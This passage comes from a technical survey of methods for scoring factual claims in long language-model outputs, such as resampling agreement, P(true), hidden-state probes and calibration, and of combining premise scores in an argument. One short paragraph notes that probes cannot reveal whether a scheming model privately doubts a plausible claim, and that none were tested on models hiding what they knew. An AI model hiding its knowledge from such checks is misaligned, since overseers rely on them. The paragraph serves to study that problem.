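The most direct method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. The score, usually called P(true), is the probability the model gives to the token "True" as its reply. The question can also include the passage the claim comes from. Where token probabilities are not available, the model can rate its confidence from 0 to 10 or choose a phrase that describes it. Bouchard and colleagues offered six phrases, from "no chance" (0%) to "almost certain" (100%).

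*Atomic Calibration* compares P(true) with and without context on three small open models and three sets of questions. Context gave an equal or better AUROC in all nine cases, and raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75 on one set. This makes sense for factual claims, because the passage shows which John Smith a claim is about. With an argument, the model might treat the text's own reasoning as evidence for the claim. An evaluator could check for this by asking about the claim with and without the context.

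### How the methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues tested scoring by agreement, graphs, questions and stated confidence on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. One set of prompts asked for 500 biographies, and the other for facts about 100 chemical elements, 100 scientific laws, 100 nerves and 100 mountains. Each model answered every prompt once and then ten more times. For the question method, it also answered one question per claim six times.

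Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the Wikipedia article on its subject. When GPT-4o regraded a sample of the claims, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them. The table shows the range over the five models, with answers to questions compared by non-contradiction.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, STEM and geography | Calibration error, biographies | Calibration error, STEM and geography |
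|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (mean entailment) | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Graph (closeness) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Graph (PageRank) | 0.69–0.77 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Claim as a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 |

The best method for each model had an AUROC of about 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other set. Plain agreement was the best method, or within 0.01 of it, in all ten combinations of model and prompt set. It also needs far fewer extra calls to a language model than the other methods, about 11 per answer with ten samples and 25 claims. By the formulas Bouchard and colleagues give, the graph needs about 31 and the questions about 176.

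Mean entailment ranked claims better than the other two ways of scoring agreement for every model on both sets. In these texts, it therefore seems right to lower a claim's score when a sample doesn't mention it. Most of the benefit of resampling comes from the first few samples. Going from one sample to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, and samples beyond the fifth added less than 0.01.

Calibration was weak, most clearly for PageRank, which ranks claims nearly as well as agreement does but has a very large calibration error. This is because PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so every claim gets a tiny score that shouldn't be read as a probability.

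Even mean entailment does poorly as a probability. On the STEM and geography prompts, about 71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were correct. Giving every claim a probability of 0.71 would yield a Brier score of about 0.21, while mean entailment scored 0.24, which is worse. For the other four models on that set, mean entailment scored the same as or worse than giving every claim the model's own accuracy. The scores would need rescaling before anyone used them in a calculation.

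The scores were more useful for filtering. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from about 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this keeps about 45 correct and 5 wrong ones, and discards about 27 correct and 23 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for a biography, but an argument could lose a premise it needs, so it seems safer to check low-scoring claims than to delete them. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtering makes text look more confident while hiding the doubtful parts, so their software reports the original answer and all the scores.

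They also tried to predict the share of correct claims in a whole answer. Averaging the claim scores worked best overall. Using the lowest score instead reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is partly because the share of correct claims is itself an average, so one wrong claim barely changes it. The result is therefore little evidence about how to score arguments that fail when a needed premise is wrong.

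There are other reasons to be careful about applying these numbers to research. The answers averaged only 80 to 156 words, so "long-form" here means a paragraph. The claim-level tests also excluded subjective claims. Under the sorting prompt, words such as "better" and "important" count as signs of subjectivity, as does room for reasonable disagreement. Claim 6, that the method is ready for use, would probably be excluded, and claim 5 might be too. The grader also marked a claim as wrong if the Wikipedia article didn't contain it, so some of the "errors" may be true facts that the article leaves out.

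### Other models and borrowed methods

*Atomic Calibration* found somewhat better rankings. It covers seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families on three sets of prompts: biographies, questions on 38 topics, and entities from real conversations with chatbots. AUROC for the share of supporting answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, and the calibration error was 6% to 14%.

Larger models rated their own claims much more accurately, but agreement did not improve with size. On biographies, the calibration error of the 0–10 rating fell from 41.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 11.4% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Between the same two models, the AUROC of agreement on the 38-topic questions fell from 0.82 to 0.77. For the largest Llama and Qwen models, self-ratings ranked claims slightly better than agreement did on those questions and on the chatbot entities,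 but agreement was still much better on biographies. The weak results of self-ratings in small models are therefore a poor guide to how self-ratings would perform in models far more capable than any of these.

The two kinds of score also make different mistakes, so it helps to combine them. With Llama 3 8B on the chatbot entities, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 and the 0–10 rating 0.80, while a weighted average of the two reached 0.87. *Atomic Calibration* proposes changing the weight according to how far the two scores differ, but this raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.88. Combining two scores of the same kind did not bring a similar gain.

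Bakman and colleagues took 19 methods for measuring confidence in short answers and tested different ways of applying them to claims. They used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 50 prompts from each of two sets. Scoring the claim as if it were a direct reply to the original prompt worked worst. Generating a question for the claim helped. Having the model answer that question again, and checking its answer against the claim as described earlier, generally worked best. Asking five questions about each claim and averaging the results nearly always worked better than asking one.

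This may explain some of the poor results that Bouchard and colleagues got from questions, since they asked only one question per claim and did not compare the answers with the claim. But even the best adaptations did noticeably worse on claims than the same methods do on short answers.

Using such scores to decide which claims to check requires a cut-off. Bouchard and colleagues found that a cut-off tuned on biographies worked almost as well on their science and geography prompts, and vice versa. Bakman and colleagues, working with short answers, found much larger losses when they moved from mathematics problems to trivia. With Llama 3, they chose cut-offs for P(true) so that each would catch a certain share of the errors. The share caught differed from that target by 3.5 percentage points on average when they tuned on trivia, and by 25.5 when they tuned on mathematics. The two findings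 are compatible, since geographical and biographical facts resemble each other more than either resembles a calculation. A cut-off for research claims should therefore be tuned on research claims.

Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation also made many methods worse in Bakman and colleagues' short-answer tests, particularly those that use GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Methods that measure agreement between resampled answers were less affected. Asking for a "clear, assertive" research summary might similarly make confidence scores less reliable.

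### Errors the model repeats

Agreement between samples is useful only if a model's errors vary more than its correct claims do. They often do, since a model that doesn't know someone's birthplace may name a different town each time. But if the model has learned a false version of the literature, in which earlier studies confirmed that fine-tuning lowers sycophancy, it will write claim 2 into every sample and the claim will score 1. Drawing more samples won't help, because they will repeat the same error.

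Errors that repeat in every sample limit the AUROC that resampling can reach. Suppose a share q of the wrong claims appears in every sample, and the method is otherwise perfect, giving every correct claim a score of 1 and every other wrong claim less. The repeated errors then tie with the correct claims, and a tie counts as half, so AUROC is 1 − q/2. If a quarter of the errors repeat every time, no amount of sampling can raise AUROC above 0.875. The harm to a reader is worse than this figure suggests, because the repeated errors get the top score and so nobody will recheck them.

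The filtering result gives some idea of how common this is. About 28 in every 100 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims were marked wrong, and roughly 5 of those 28 were in the better-scoring half. That is about one in ten of the claims in that half, though some of them may be true facts missing from Wikipedia.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by which methods could detect them. Its name comes from the four types in this table, where a "judge" is a second language model that assesses the answer.

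| | Wrong answer varies between samples | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: agreement or a judge can detect it | Entrenched: only a judge can |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three can detect it | Knotted: token probability or a judge can |

To catch entrenched errors, the judge needs to be a model from a different developer. Even then, it may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. For example, both models could easily have learned a false belief about the sycophancy literature that is common on the web.

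Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using four sets of short questions. On a set of trivia, the best agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama, but only about 0.65 for the other two. Token probabilities and judges also did worse on those two models. Chauhan attributes this to entrenched errors making up a larger share of the errors of more capable models. If that continues, resampling will become less useful as models improve, even as they make fewer errors overall. *Atomic Calibration*'s result on the 38-topic questions is consistent with this, but neither study covers the models of 2026.

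The methods failed most clearly on 500 questions that have no answer, where all of them scored at about chance or below. The models gave confident made-up answers to 88% to 93% of these questions. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of P(true) dropped from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331, which means that wrong responses tended to get higher confidence scores than right ones. Chauhan attributes this to confident answers that the model repeats in every sample.

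The evidence for the repetition is weaker than the evidence for the failure. For GPT-4o and Gemini, answers counted as agreeing only if they matched word for word. They never did, so every question got the same score, and the measure can't show that the answers agreed. Llama's results are more informative, with 62% of its answers in the entrenched group and 27% in the drift group.

Unanswerable questions are common in research. The available evidence may not show why fine-tuning worked, for example, but a model will usually give a reason anyway. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions first and declining to answer them, rather than relying on a confidence score to flag invented answers.

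All these tests used questions with a single short answer. For longer texts, Chauhan sketches a version that sorts each claim separately, using the share of samples that contain the claim and the token probabilities of the words that express it. Nobody has tested it. Chauhan names two unsolved problems: how to match claims across samples that phrase or order them differently, and which token probability to use when the same claim appears in different words.

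### What a fresh sample means for an argument

Ten biographies of the same astronaut will mostly mention the same missions, so a mission that appears in only one of them is suspicious. But arguments can reach the same conclusion by different routes, so a true claim may appear in only one of them. For example, a model might prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers by showing that no two Fermat numbers (3, 5, 17, 257 and so on) share a factor. That claim is true, but most fresh proofs will probably follow Euclid and never mention Fermat numbers, so it will get a score near 0.

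Ignoring samples that don't mention a claim makes agreement much worse at separating true factual claims from false ones. In *Atomic Calibration*, it lowered the AUROC of agreement for Llama 3 8B from 0.83 to 0.64 on biographies and from 0.77 to 0.59 on the 38-topic questions. The other small models lost similar amounts. When a model invents a detail, other samples usually leave it out instead of contradicting it, so ignoring those samples discards much of the evidence that the detail is false.

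The same study shows that a claim's absence from other samples can also be misleading. Agreement was lowest in the middle of the answers, where samples tend to cover different details, and higher at the start and end, where they make general statements such as "[a person] is famous". The middle of a research report usually contains the methods and specific results, so claims there could score low just because they are specific, while a vague conclusion scores high.

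None of these studies resampled a research argument. For the sycophancy paragraph, the results of resampling would probably depend on the type of claim and on what the prompt contains. If the prompt includes the experiment log, every write-up will copy the fall from 31% to 12%, and claim 1 will score close to 1. That score would show that the model reads the log consistently, which it would do even if a bug in the test had produced the numbers. Without the log, the model would have to guess the numbers, and disagreement between write-ups would not be evidence about the experiment.

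Claim 4, that the test set measures the model's general tendency, is even harder to score. It is an unstated premise, so the fresh write-ups probably won't state it either. Mean entailment and the share of supporting answers would then both be near 0. The version that ignores silent answers is undefined (0/0) if no answer supports or contradicts the claim. Yet every write-up that reaches the paper's conclusion may depend on this premise.

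For arguments, it therefore seems better to resample the judgment rather than the text. A researcher could give the model the evidence and one claim, without the argument built on it, and ask several times whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Every sample then includes a verdict on the claim, and the share of supporting verdicts no longer depends on which route a newly generated argument takes. For claim 4, the evidence would include the test questions and the 2,000 training examples, so that the model could compare them. Some of the samples should come from a different developer's model, since one model can make the same mistake every time. The studies above tested parts of this procedure on facts, but the combination is a suggestion and would have to be tested on research claims that experts have already judged.

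## Scoring claims from the model's hidden states

A probe is much cheaper than resampling and doesn't depend on samples disagreeing. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a claim is correct from the hidden states that a model computes at each token and layer. The most common kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is one hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, −0.8) and b = 0.3, then w · h = 0.5 − 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.7. Adding b gives −1.4, so p = σ(−1.4), which is about 0.20.

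Researchers find w and b by training on labeled claims, so a probe can reproduce errors in the labels and may fail on text unlike its training data. It also needs access to hidden states, which providers of closed models don't usually give. But researchers can run a closed model's text through an open model and apply the probe to the open model's hidden states.

Probe designs differ mainly in whether the model is processing the claim alone or the whole answer so far when the probe reads its hidden states.

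### Probing the claim alone

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) have a model write an answer of up to 512 tokens, then use GPT-4o-mini to split it into atomic claims that make sense without the surrounding text. They feed each claim back into a model without the prompt or the rest of the answer. A probe reads the hidden state of the claim's last token and outputs the probability that the claim is true.

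The token position matters because a language model computes each hidden state from the current token and the ones before it, so only the hidden state at the end of a claim can reflect the whole claim. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on validation data was about 0.80 at the last token, 0.77 at the one before it and 0.55 at the first. A more flexible classifier built from decision trees did only marginally better than the linear one, and reading several layers together did not help significantly.

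Han and colleagues trained their probes on answers about a mix of topics and tested them on biographies of 30 people. Automatic fact-checkers supplied the labels. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.73 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.76 for the 405-billion-parameter one, a small gain for a model 135 times as large. In the same tests, the probes outperformed semantic entropy and P(true). They did about as well as closeness centrality and a method combining agreement and stated confidence, with up to 100 times less computation.

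These results come from the easier direction of transfer. When Han and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B probe on biographies and tested it on mixed topics, its test AUROC was 0.71 instead of 0.75, although its validation score was higher (0.86 instead of 0.80). A probe trained on a narrow kind of text can therefore look better during development than it turns out to be. Research arguments differ from both datasets, so the drop could be larger for them.

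Han and colleagues also describe the scores as well calibrated for every model except the smallest. Their evidence is that accuracy rises as they discard the lowest-scoring claims, but this only shows that the scores rank claims well. Method A in the table of ten claims would pass the same test, although it gave every claim at least 90%. Anyone who wants to use the probe's scores as probabilities should first check them against claims with known answers.

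Having the model read a claim alone has some advantages for research. The text's reasoning can't sway the score, which was a concern with asking for P(true) with the passage included. The method also doesn't require finding a good question for the claim. It can score an unstated premise once someone writes it out, such as claim 4 of the sycophancy paragraph (that the test set measures the model's general tendency).

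The disadvantage is that the model processes each claim without the argument that supports it. A model that processes only "Fine-tuning on 2,000 corrected examples cut the model's sycophancy rate on the team's test set from 31% to 12%" has no experiment log, so its hidden states can reflect at most whether such a result is plausible. Claim 5, that the method removes the tendency, needs to be checked against the results, which are also missing. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they treat claims as independent even though the truth of one can affect another. They also found that removing subjective claims generally improved the probes' performance, which suggests that interpretations are harder to score, or at least harder to label.

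### Reading every token in context

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to catch fabrications while the model is still writing. Their probe skips the splitting step and gives every token a score:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and pᵢ is the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity (usually a name, date, quantity or citation). High scores are therefore bad, unlike those from the probe for isolated claims. Each token stays in the full answer, so hᵢ can reflect the prompt and the answer up to token i, but nothing after it.

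An entity often covers several tokens, and its score is the highest pᵢ among them. An average would dilute the signal when only some of the tokens are wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error might be only in the last two digits, and the other tokens would look normal.

Training has to take account of this too. The basic ingredient is binary cross-entropy, BCE(y, p), which is −log p when the label y is 1 (hallucinated) and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The full loss is

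L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The left-hand sum covers all tokens. Its weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities. The right-hand sum covers the entities s, and the maximum is over the tokens in each entity.

Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" get scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the date is wrong. Leaving out the weights, the token-by-token loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, which penalises the probe heavily for low scores on harmless words. The loss on the maximum is only 0.11. If the date were right, the loss on the maximum would be 2.30, because a single high score is enough to cause a false alarm. Obeso and colleagues gradually raise ω from 0 to 1, so that training starts with a signal from every token and ends focused on the most informative one.

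They also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. Unlike a linear probe, adapters can change what the model writes. With a penalty on such changes, Llama 3.1 8B's output stayed almost the same, and this version still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by marking the entities in each answer and searching the web for evidence about them. About 1,000 of the training prompts asked for references and 500 were about legal cases, so they cover some of what a research report contains. In total, Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 training samples for their two main models.

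### How many errors a token probe catches

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows the share of errors that the LoRA probe catches if the user accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct items.

| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, LoRA probe | Errors caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
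| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with LoRA probes scoring 0.89 and 0.90 on the two kinds of long answer. Methods based on token probabilities scored at most 0.76 on long answers from either model. Obeso and colleagues also asked the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination, and report that their probes consistently beat the baselines on long text.

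The medical result is the most encouraging, because the training data contained none of the medical prompts. The probes weren't trained on the mathematics problems either, but each solution there is scored by its highest-scoring token and labeled by whether its final answer is correct. A high score therefore doesn't show which step went wrong.

The higher AUROC here (0.90, compared with 0.76 in the tests on isolated claims) may have causes other than reading in context. Obeso and colleagues scored entities, which are easier to pin down than whole claims, and they had more training data and different labels. No study described here compares scoring in context with scoring in isolation on the same claims.

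Suppose a report contains 100 claims and 20 of them are wrong. If the probe works as well on claims as on entities, catching 70% of errors with a 10% false alarm rate, it flags 14 of the wrong claims and 8 of the 80 correct ones. A reader then finds 70% of the errors by checking 22 claims. The other 6 errors are among the 78 unflagged claims, so about 1 in 13 of those is still wrong, and any of these errors could be in a premise the argument needs.

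The flags become less useful as errors become rarer. If only 5 of the 100 claims were wrong, the same probe would flag 3 or 4 of them along with 9 or 10 correct ones, so roughly three in four flags would be false alarms. This matters for strong models because they make fewer mistakes, and readers still need to find them.

Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer short factual questions and automatically replaced its answer with "I don't know" whenever a probe's score for a token crossed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for deployment.

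Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many short examples they used. Probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short answers. Trivia questions with short answers are easy to label, but they seem to be a poor substitute for labelled research text.

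#### The labels

Obeso and colleagues compared their automatic labels for 50 entities with the judgments of a person who searched the web independently, and the two agreed on 84%. In another check, a model rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The labelling system found 729 of them (81%), but it also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted as hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues point out that real answers may be harder to label than these rewritten passages. Label errors limit what a probe can learn and make its measured accuracy less certain.

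If Claude couldn't find enough information about an entity, Obeso and colleagues counted it as hallucinated. That rule is reasonable for a biography of a well-known person, but it is a particular problem for research because nobody can find an unpublished experiment on the web. The fall from 31% to 12% would get the same label as an invented figure. A probe trained with this rule might learn to flag results simply because they are new.

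#### Errors that are not in a name or a number

A sentence can be false even when every name and date in it is real. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational. To capture them, their system sometimes marked whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", but the median marked span was only five tokens long. The researchers did not explicitly target reasoning errors or statements that contradict a document in the prompt.

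In the sycophancy paragraph, this design can score the three figures in the first sentence. It may find nothing to flag in "Earlier work found the same", which names no study, although a fabricated author and year would be a good target. The inference that a lower test score means the tendency is missing contains no entity, and claim 4 has no tokens to score because the paragraph never states it. Token reading therefore seems more useful for references and figures than for the inferences that connect them.

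A compromise would be to give the model the evidence and one claim but not the argument, as suggested for resampling, and to read the hidden state at the claim's last token. That state could then reflect the evidence as well as the claim, and the probe could still score unstated premises. The probe would need training on experts' judgments of claims presented in the same way. None of the studies here tested this suggestion.

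### Checking claims from any source

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model can judge an atomic claim from what it learned in training, without a search engine or the text the claim came from. The claims may come from people, templates or language models, since a probe that reads isolated claims doesn't need to know who wrote them.

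Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The trainable methods mostly learned from one dataset, made from questions about entities of varying popularity, so results on the other eight show how well those methods carry over to new material. They also built their own method, INTRA, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens in a claim, computes a separate score at each layer in the middle third of the model, and combines those scores.

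| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.73 |
| Asking the model for a score | 0.72 |
| Best existing probe | 0.72 |
| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.69 |
| Asking the model for a score, with search results | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.84 |

(All rows except the last are averages over the three open models.)

INTRA had the best average of the methods that use these open models without search, but it beat simply asking the model by only about 0.01. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave the model ten examples and told it to reason before answering, which may explain why stated scores did better here than in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. INTRA takes far less compute, since the model doesn't have to write out any reasoning. But GPT-4.1 did much better than any probe on the small models, and it needed no access to hidden states.

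The results also show that a probe's performance can vary widely between models and types of claim. The probe that Vazhentsev and colleagues call Mass Mean averaged 0.73 with Phi-4-mini but 0.59 with Ministral 8B. It did well on the kind of claims its inventors had used, which were generated from templates (for example, which country a city is in), but badly on claims from long answers. Published results from one model and one dataset are therefore weak evidence of how a probe will perform on others.

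None of this tests judgments about an argument. Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only claims that describe a unique characteristic of a single entity, which excludes most interpretations and many comparisons between experiments.

### Whose confidence a probe reads

Probes on another model's hidden states often score claims almost as well as probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Because the other model has only the finished words, this suggests that probes do not mainly detect uncertainty hidden inside the model that wrote them.

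Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five open models and used each probe to score the other models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what a model's own probe achieved. Han and colleagues found the same within the Llama family. On claims written by the 405-billion-parameter model, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the large model's own probe. Probes did less well on claims from other companies' models. Probes on Llama models scored 0.62 to 0.71 on claims from GPT-4o-mini, and probes on four open models scored 0.55 to 0.73 on claims from three older closed systems.

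Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, argue that an outside model can be better than the model that wrote the text at finding the token where a hallucination begins. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. Random guessing would score 0.024 in their main test, the share of tokens that begin a hallucination. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.36 on its own text, while the slightly larger Gemma 2 scored 0.47 on the same text.

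Gemma 2 may be the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also ran SmolLM2 on text from the much larger Mistral 7B. SmolLM2's best score was 0.242, and Mistral's was 0.221. The evidence is thin because the test set had only 57 tokens that began a hallucination, each result came from a single training run, and the two simplest classifiers did slightly better with Mistral on its own text. It still suggests that the model that wrote the text has no large advantage.

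The simplest explanation is that probes mostly measure general plausibility, which any competent model can estimate from the text. That would make them useful for checking closed models and human authors, but less suited to research, where a surprising result may be true and a conventional explanation false. The false belief about earlier sycophancy studies from the last section would probably get a high score from a probe on any model that had learned it from the same websites.

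But transfer could also succeed if each model's hidden states reflect its own uncertainty. Models learn from overlapping data, so they probably share many gaps in knowledge. When Llama has no reliable information about a minor historian, Mistral may have none either. Han and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as a likely reason for the transfer. The cross-model tests by Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA probes, which partly retrain the model as a detector, so these tests are weaker evidence about what the model's hidden states contained before that training.

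A better test would use questions that the author model often gets wrong and an outside model nearly always gets right, and others where the reverse holds. If the author's hidden states predict its errors better than the outside model's hidden states do, even on questions the outside model gets right, the probe is detecting something specific to the author, which averages over all claims can't show.

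The distinction also matters if a model might be scheming. A plausibility score from an outside model has the advantage of not depending on the author's honesty, but it can't show that the author privately doubts a plausible claim. The probes above learned to predict whether claims are true, and none of these studies tested them on models that were deliberately hiding what they knew.

### Hidden states and stated confidence

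Work on short questions gives better evidence that hidden states carry information specific to the model writing the answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its predictions couldn't be based on how plausible an answer looked. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. Some of that correlation could still reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

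Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict the confidence the model states when asked how likely it is to answer correctly. They compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

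The perpendicular directions alone don't prove this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give matching scores. For example, if every hidden state had the form (t, t), probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both output t. The result does show that the two probes combine the numbers in the hidden state differently, but comparing their scores directly with the model's accuracy is more informative.

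*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compares stated confidence with hidden-state probes for Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence about 98% of the time, and its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.55. Probes on its hidden states scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. The hidden states of this small model therefore contained much more information about correctness than its stated confidence.

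Training can close part of the gap. Cacioli fine-tuned the same model to state how often its sampled answers were correct. The version planned in advance failed because its training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. A later version that included such examples raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.77, but accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used another form of calibration training to reduce Llama 3 8B's average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, within about five percentage points of the model's accuracy. The paper's analysis suggests that training improved the link between hidden states and stated confidence rather than just lowering every number.

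Stated confidence isn't always badly calibrated, though. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of about 0.04 each for stated confidence, repeated answers and internal signals, although each was measured on a somewhat different set of questions. Repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning they better separated groups of questions with high accuracy from groups with low accuracy.

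When and how someone asks for the confidence may also matter. Miao and Ungar compared models that only rated their confidence with models that also solved the problem in the same response. They computed a confidence direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states of high- and low-confidence cases, and an accuracy direction in the same way. The two directions were weakly aligned when the model only gave a rating, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, but opposed when it also solved the problem, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

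Miao and Ungar also changed the model's stated confidence by adding a multiple of the confidence direction to its hidden states. On mathematics questions, this moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. When the model solved and rated a problem in the same run, stronger changes also made its answers less accurate. Their proposed correction therefore lets the model solve the problem with its hidden states unchanged, then uses a separate run to adjust its stated confidence to match the probe's estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

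This suggests asking for confidence in a separate request after the model finishes a research report, instead of having it attach a percentage to each claim as it writes. Miao and Ungar tested only short questions on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the advantage may be smaller or absent for a stronger model that has just written ten pages.

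## Combining the scores of claims that depend on each other

Once every claim in the sycophancy paragraph has a score, a reader will want to know how far to trust the conclusion. Averaging the scores works well for a list of facts. If ten calibrated scores average 0.80, the expected number of correct claims is eight, however the claims depend on one another, because the expected total is the sum of the separate probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues also found that averages predicted the share of correct claims best.

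An argument is different because it fails if any needed premise is false. Suppose the claims have these invented scores:

| Claim | Confidence | Needed for claim 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sycophancy fell from 31% to 12% on the test set | 0.95 | yes |
| 3. It also fell in a second model family | 0.90 | yes |
| 4. The test set measures the general tendency | 0.85 | yes |
| 2. Earlier studies found a reduction too | 0.80 | no |

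The recommendation is about the next model, so it needs claim 5 (that the method removes the tendency) to hold for models in general. From here on, claim 5 has that broader meaning. An effect in a single model family would not establish it, so claim 3 is now a needed premise. The table of six claims lists claim 3 as only extra support, which is right if claim 5 is about the one model in the main experiment.

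The three needed premises have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, which average 0.90. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.73. A reader who goes by the average will expect at least one false premise one time in ten, when the chance is actually more than one in four.

The calculation should exclude the citation. Including it would lower the product to 0.58, as if the conclusion depended on it. If the citation is false, the paragraph contains an error, but the experiment still supports the conclusion. Any support the earlier studies provide belongs in the score for claim 5.

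### How much dependence can matter

The figure of 0.73 assumes that the premises are independent, which nobody has checked. Even without that assumption, the separate scores limit what the joint probability can be:

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min pᵢ

The upper limit is 0.85, the probability of the least likely premise, because all the premises can be true only when that one is. The lower limit is 0.70, because the chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, which is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30.

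Both limits can be reached. Suppose claim 1 is false in 5 of 100 equally likely possibilities, claim 3 in 10 and claim 4 in 15. If these cases never overlap, everything is true in the other 70. If they overlap as much as possible, the 5 lie inside the 10 and the 10 inside the 15, so everything is true in the other 85.

For three strong premises the range is narrow enough that dependence hardly matters. It widens quickly in longer arguments, as these figures for premises at 0.95 show:

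| Needed premises | Average | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Unless readers know how an argument's twenty premises depend on one another, they can infer almost nothing about the whole argument from the separate scores. Small calibration errors also build up. If each of twenty independent premises has a true probability of 0.92 instead of 0.95, the joint probability is 0.19, about half of what the scores imply.

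Premises from the same experiment often fail together. For example, a bug in the script that marks the test answers could invalidate both claims 1 and 3. When failures overlap, the probability that all the claims are true is higher than the product of their individual probabilities, so the probability that the sycophancy argument holds is likely between 0.73 and 0.85.

### From the premises to the conclusion

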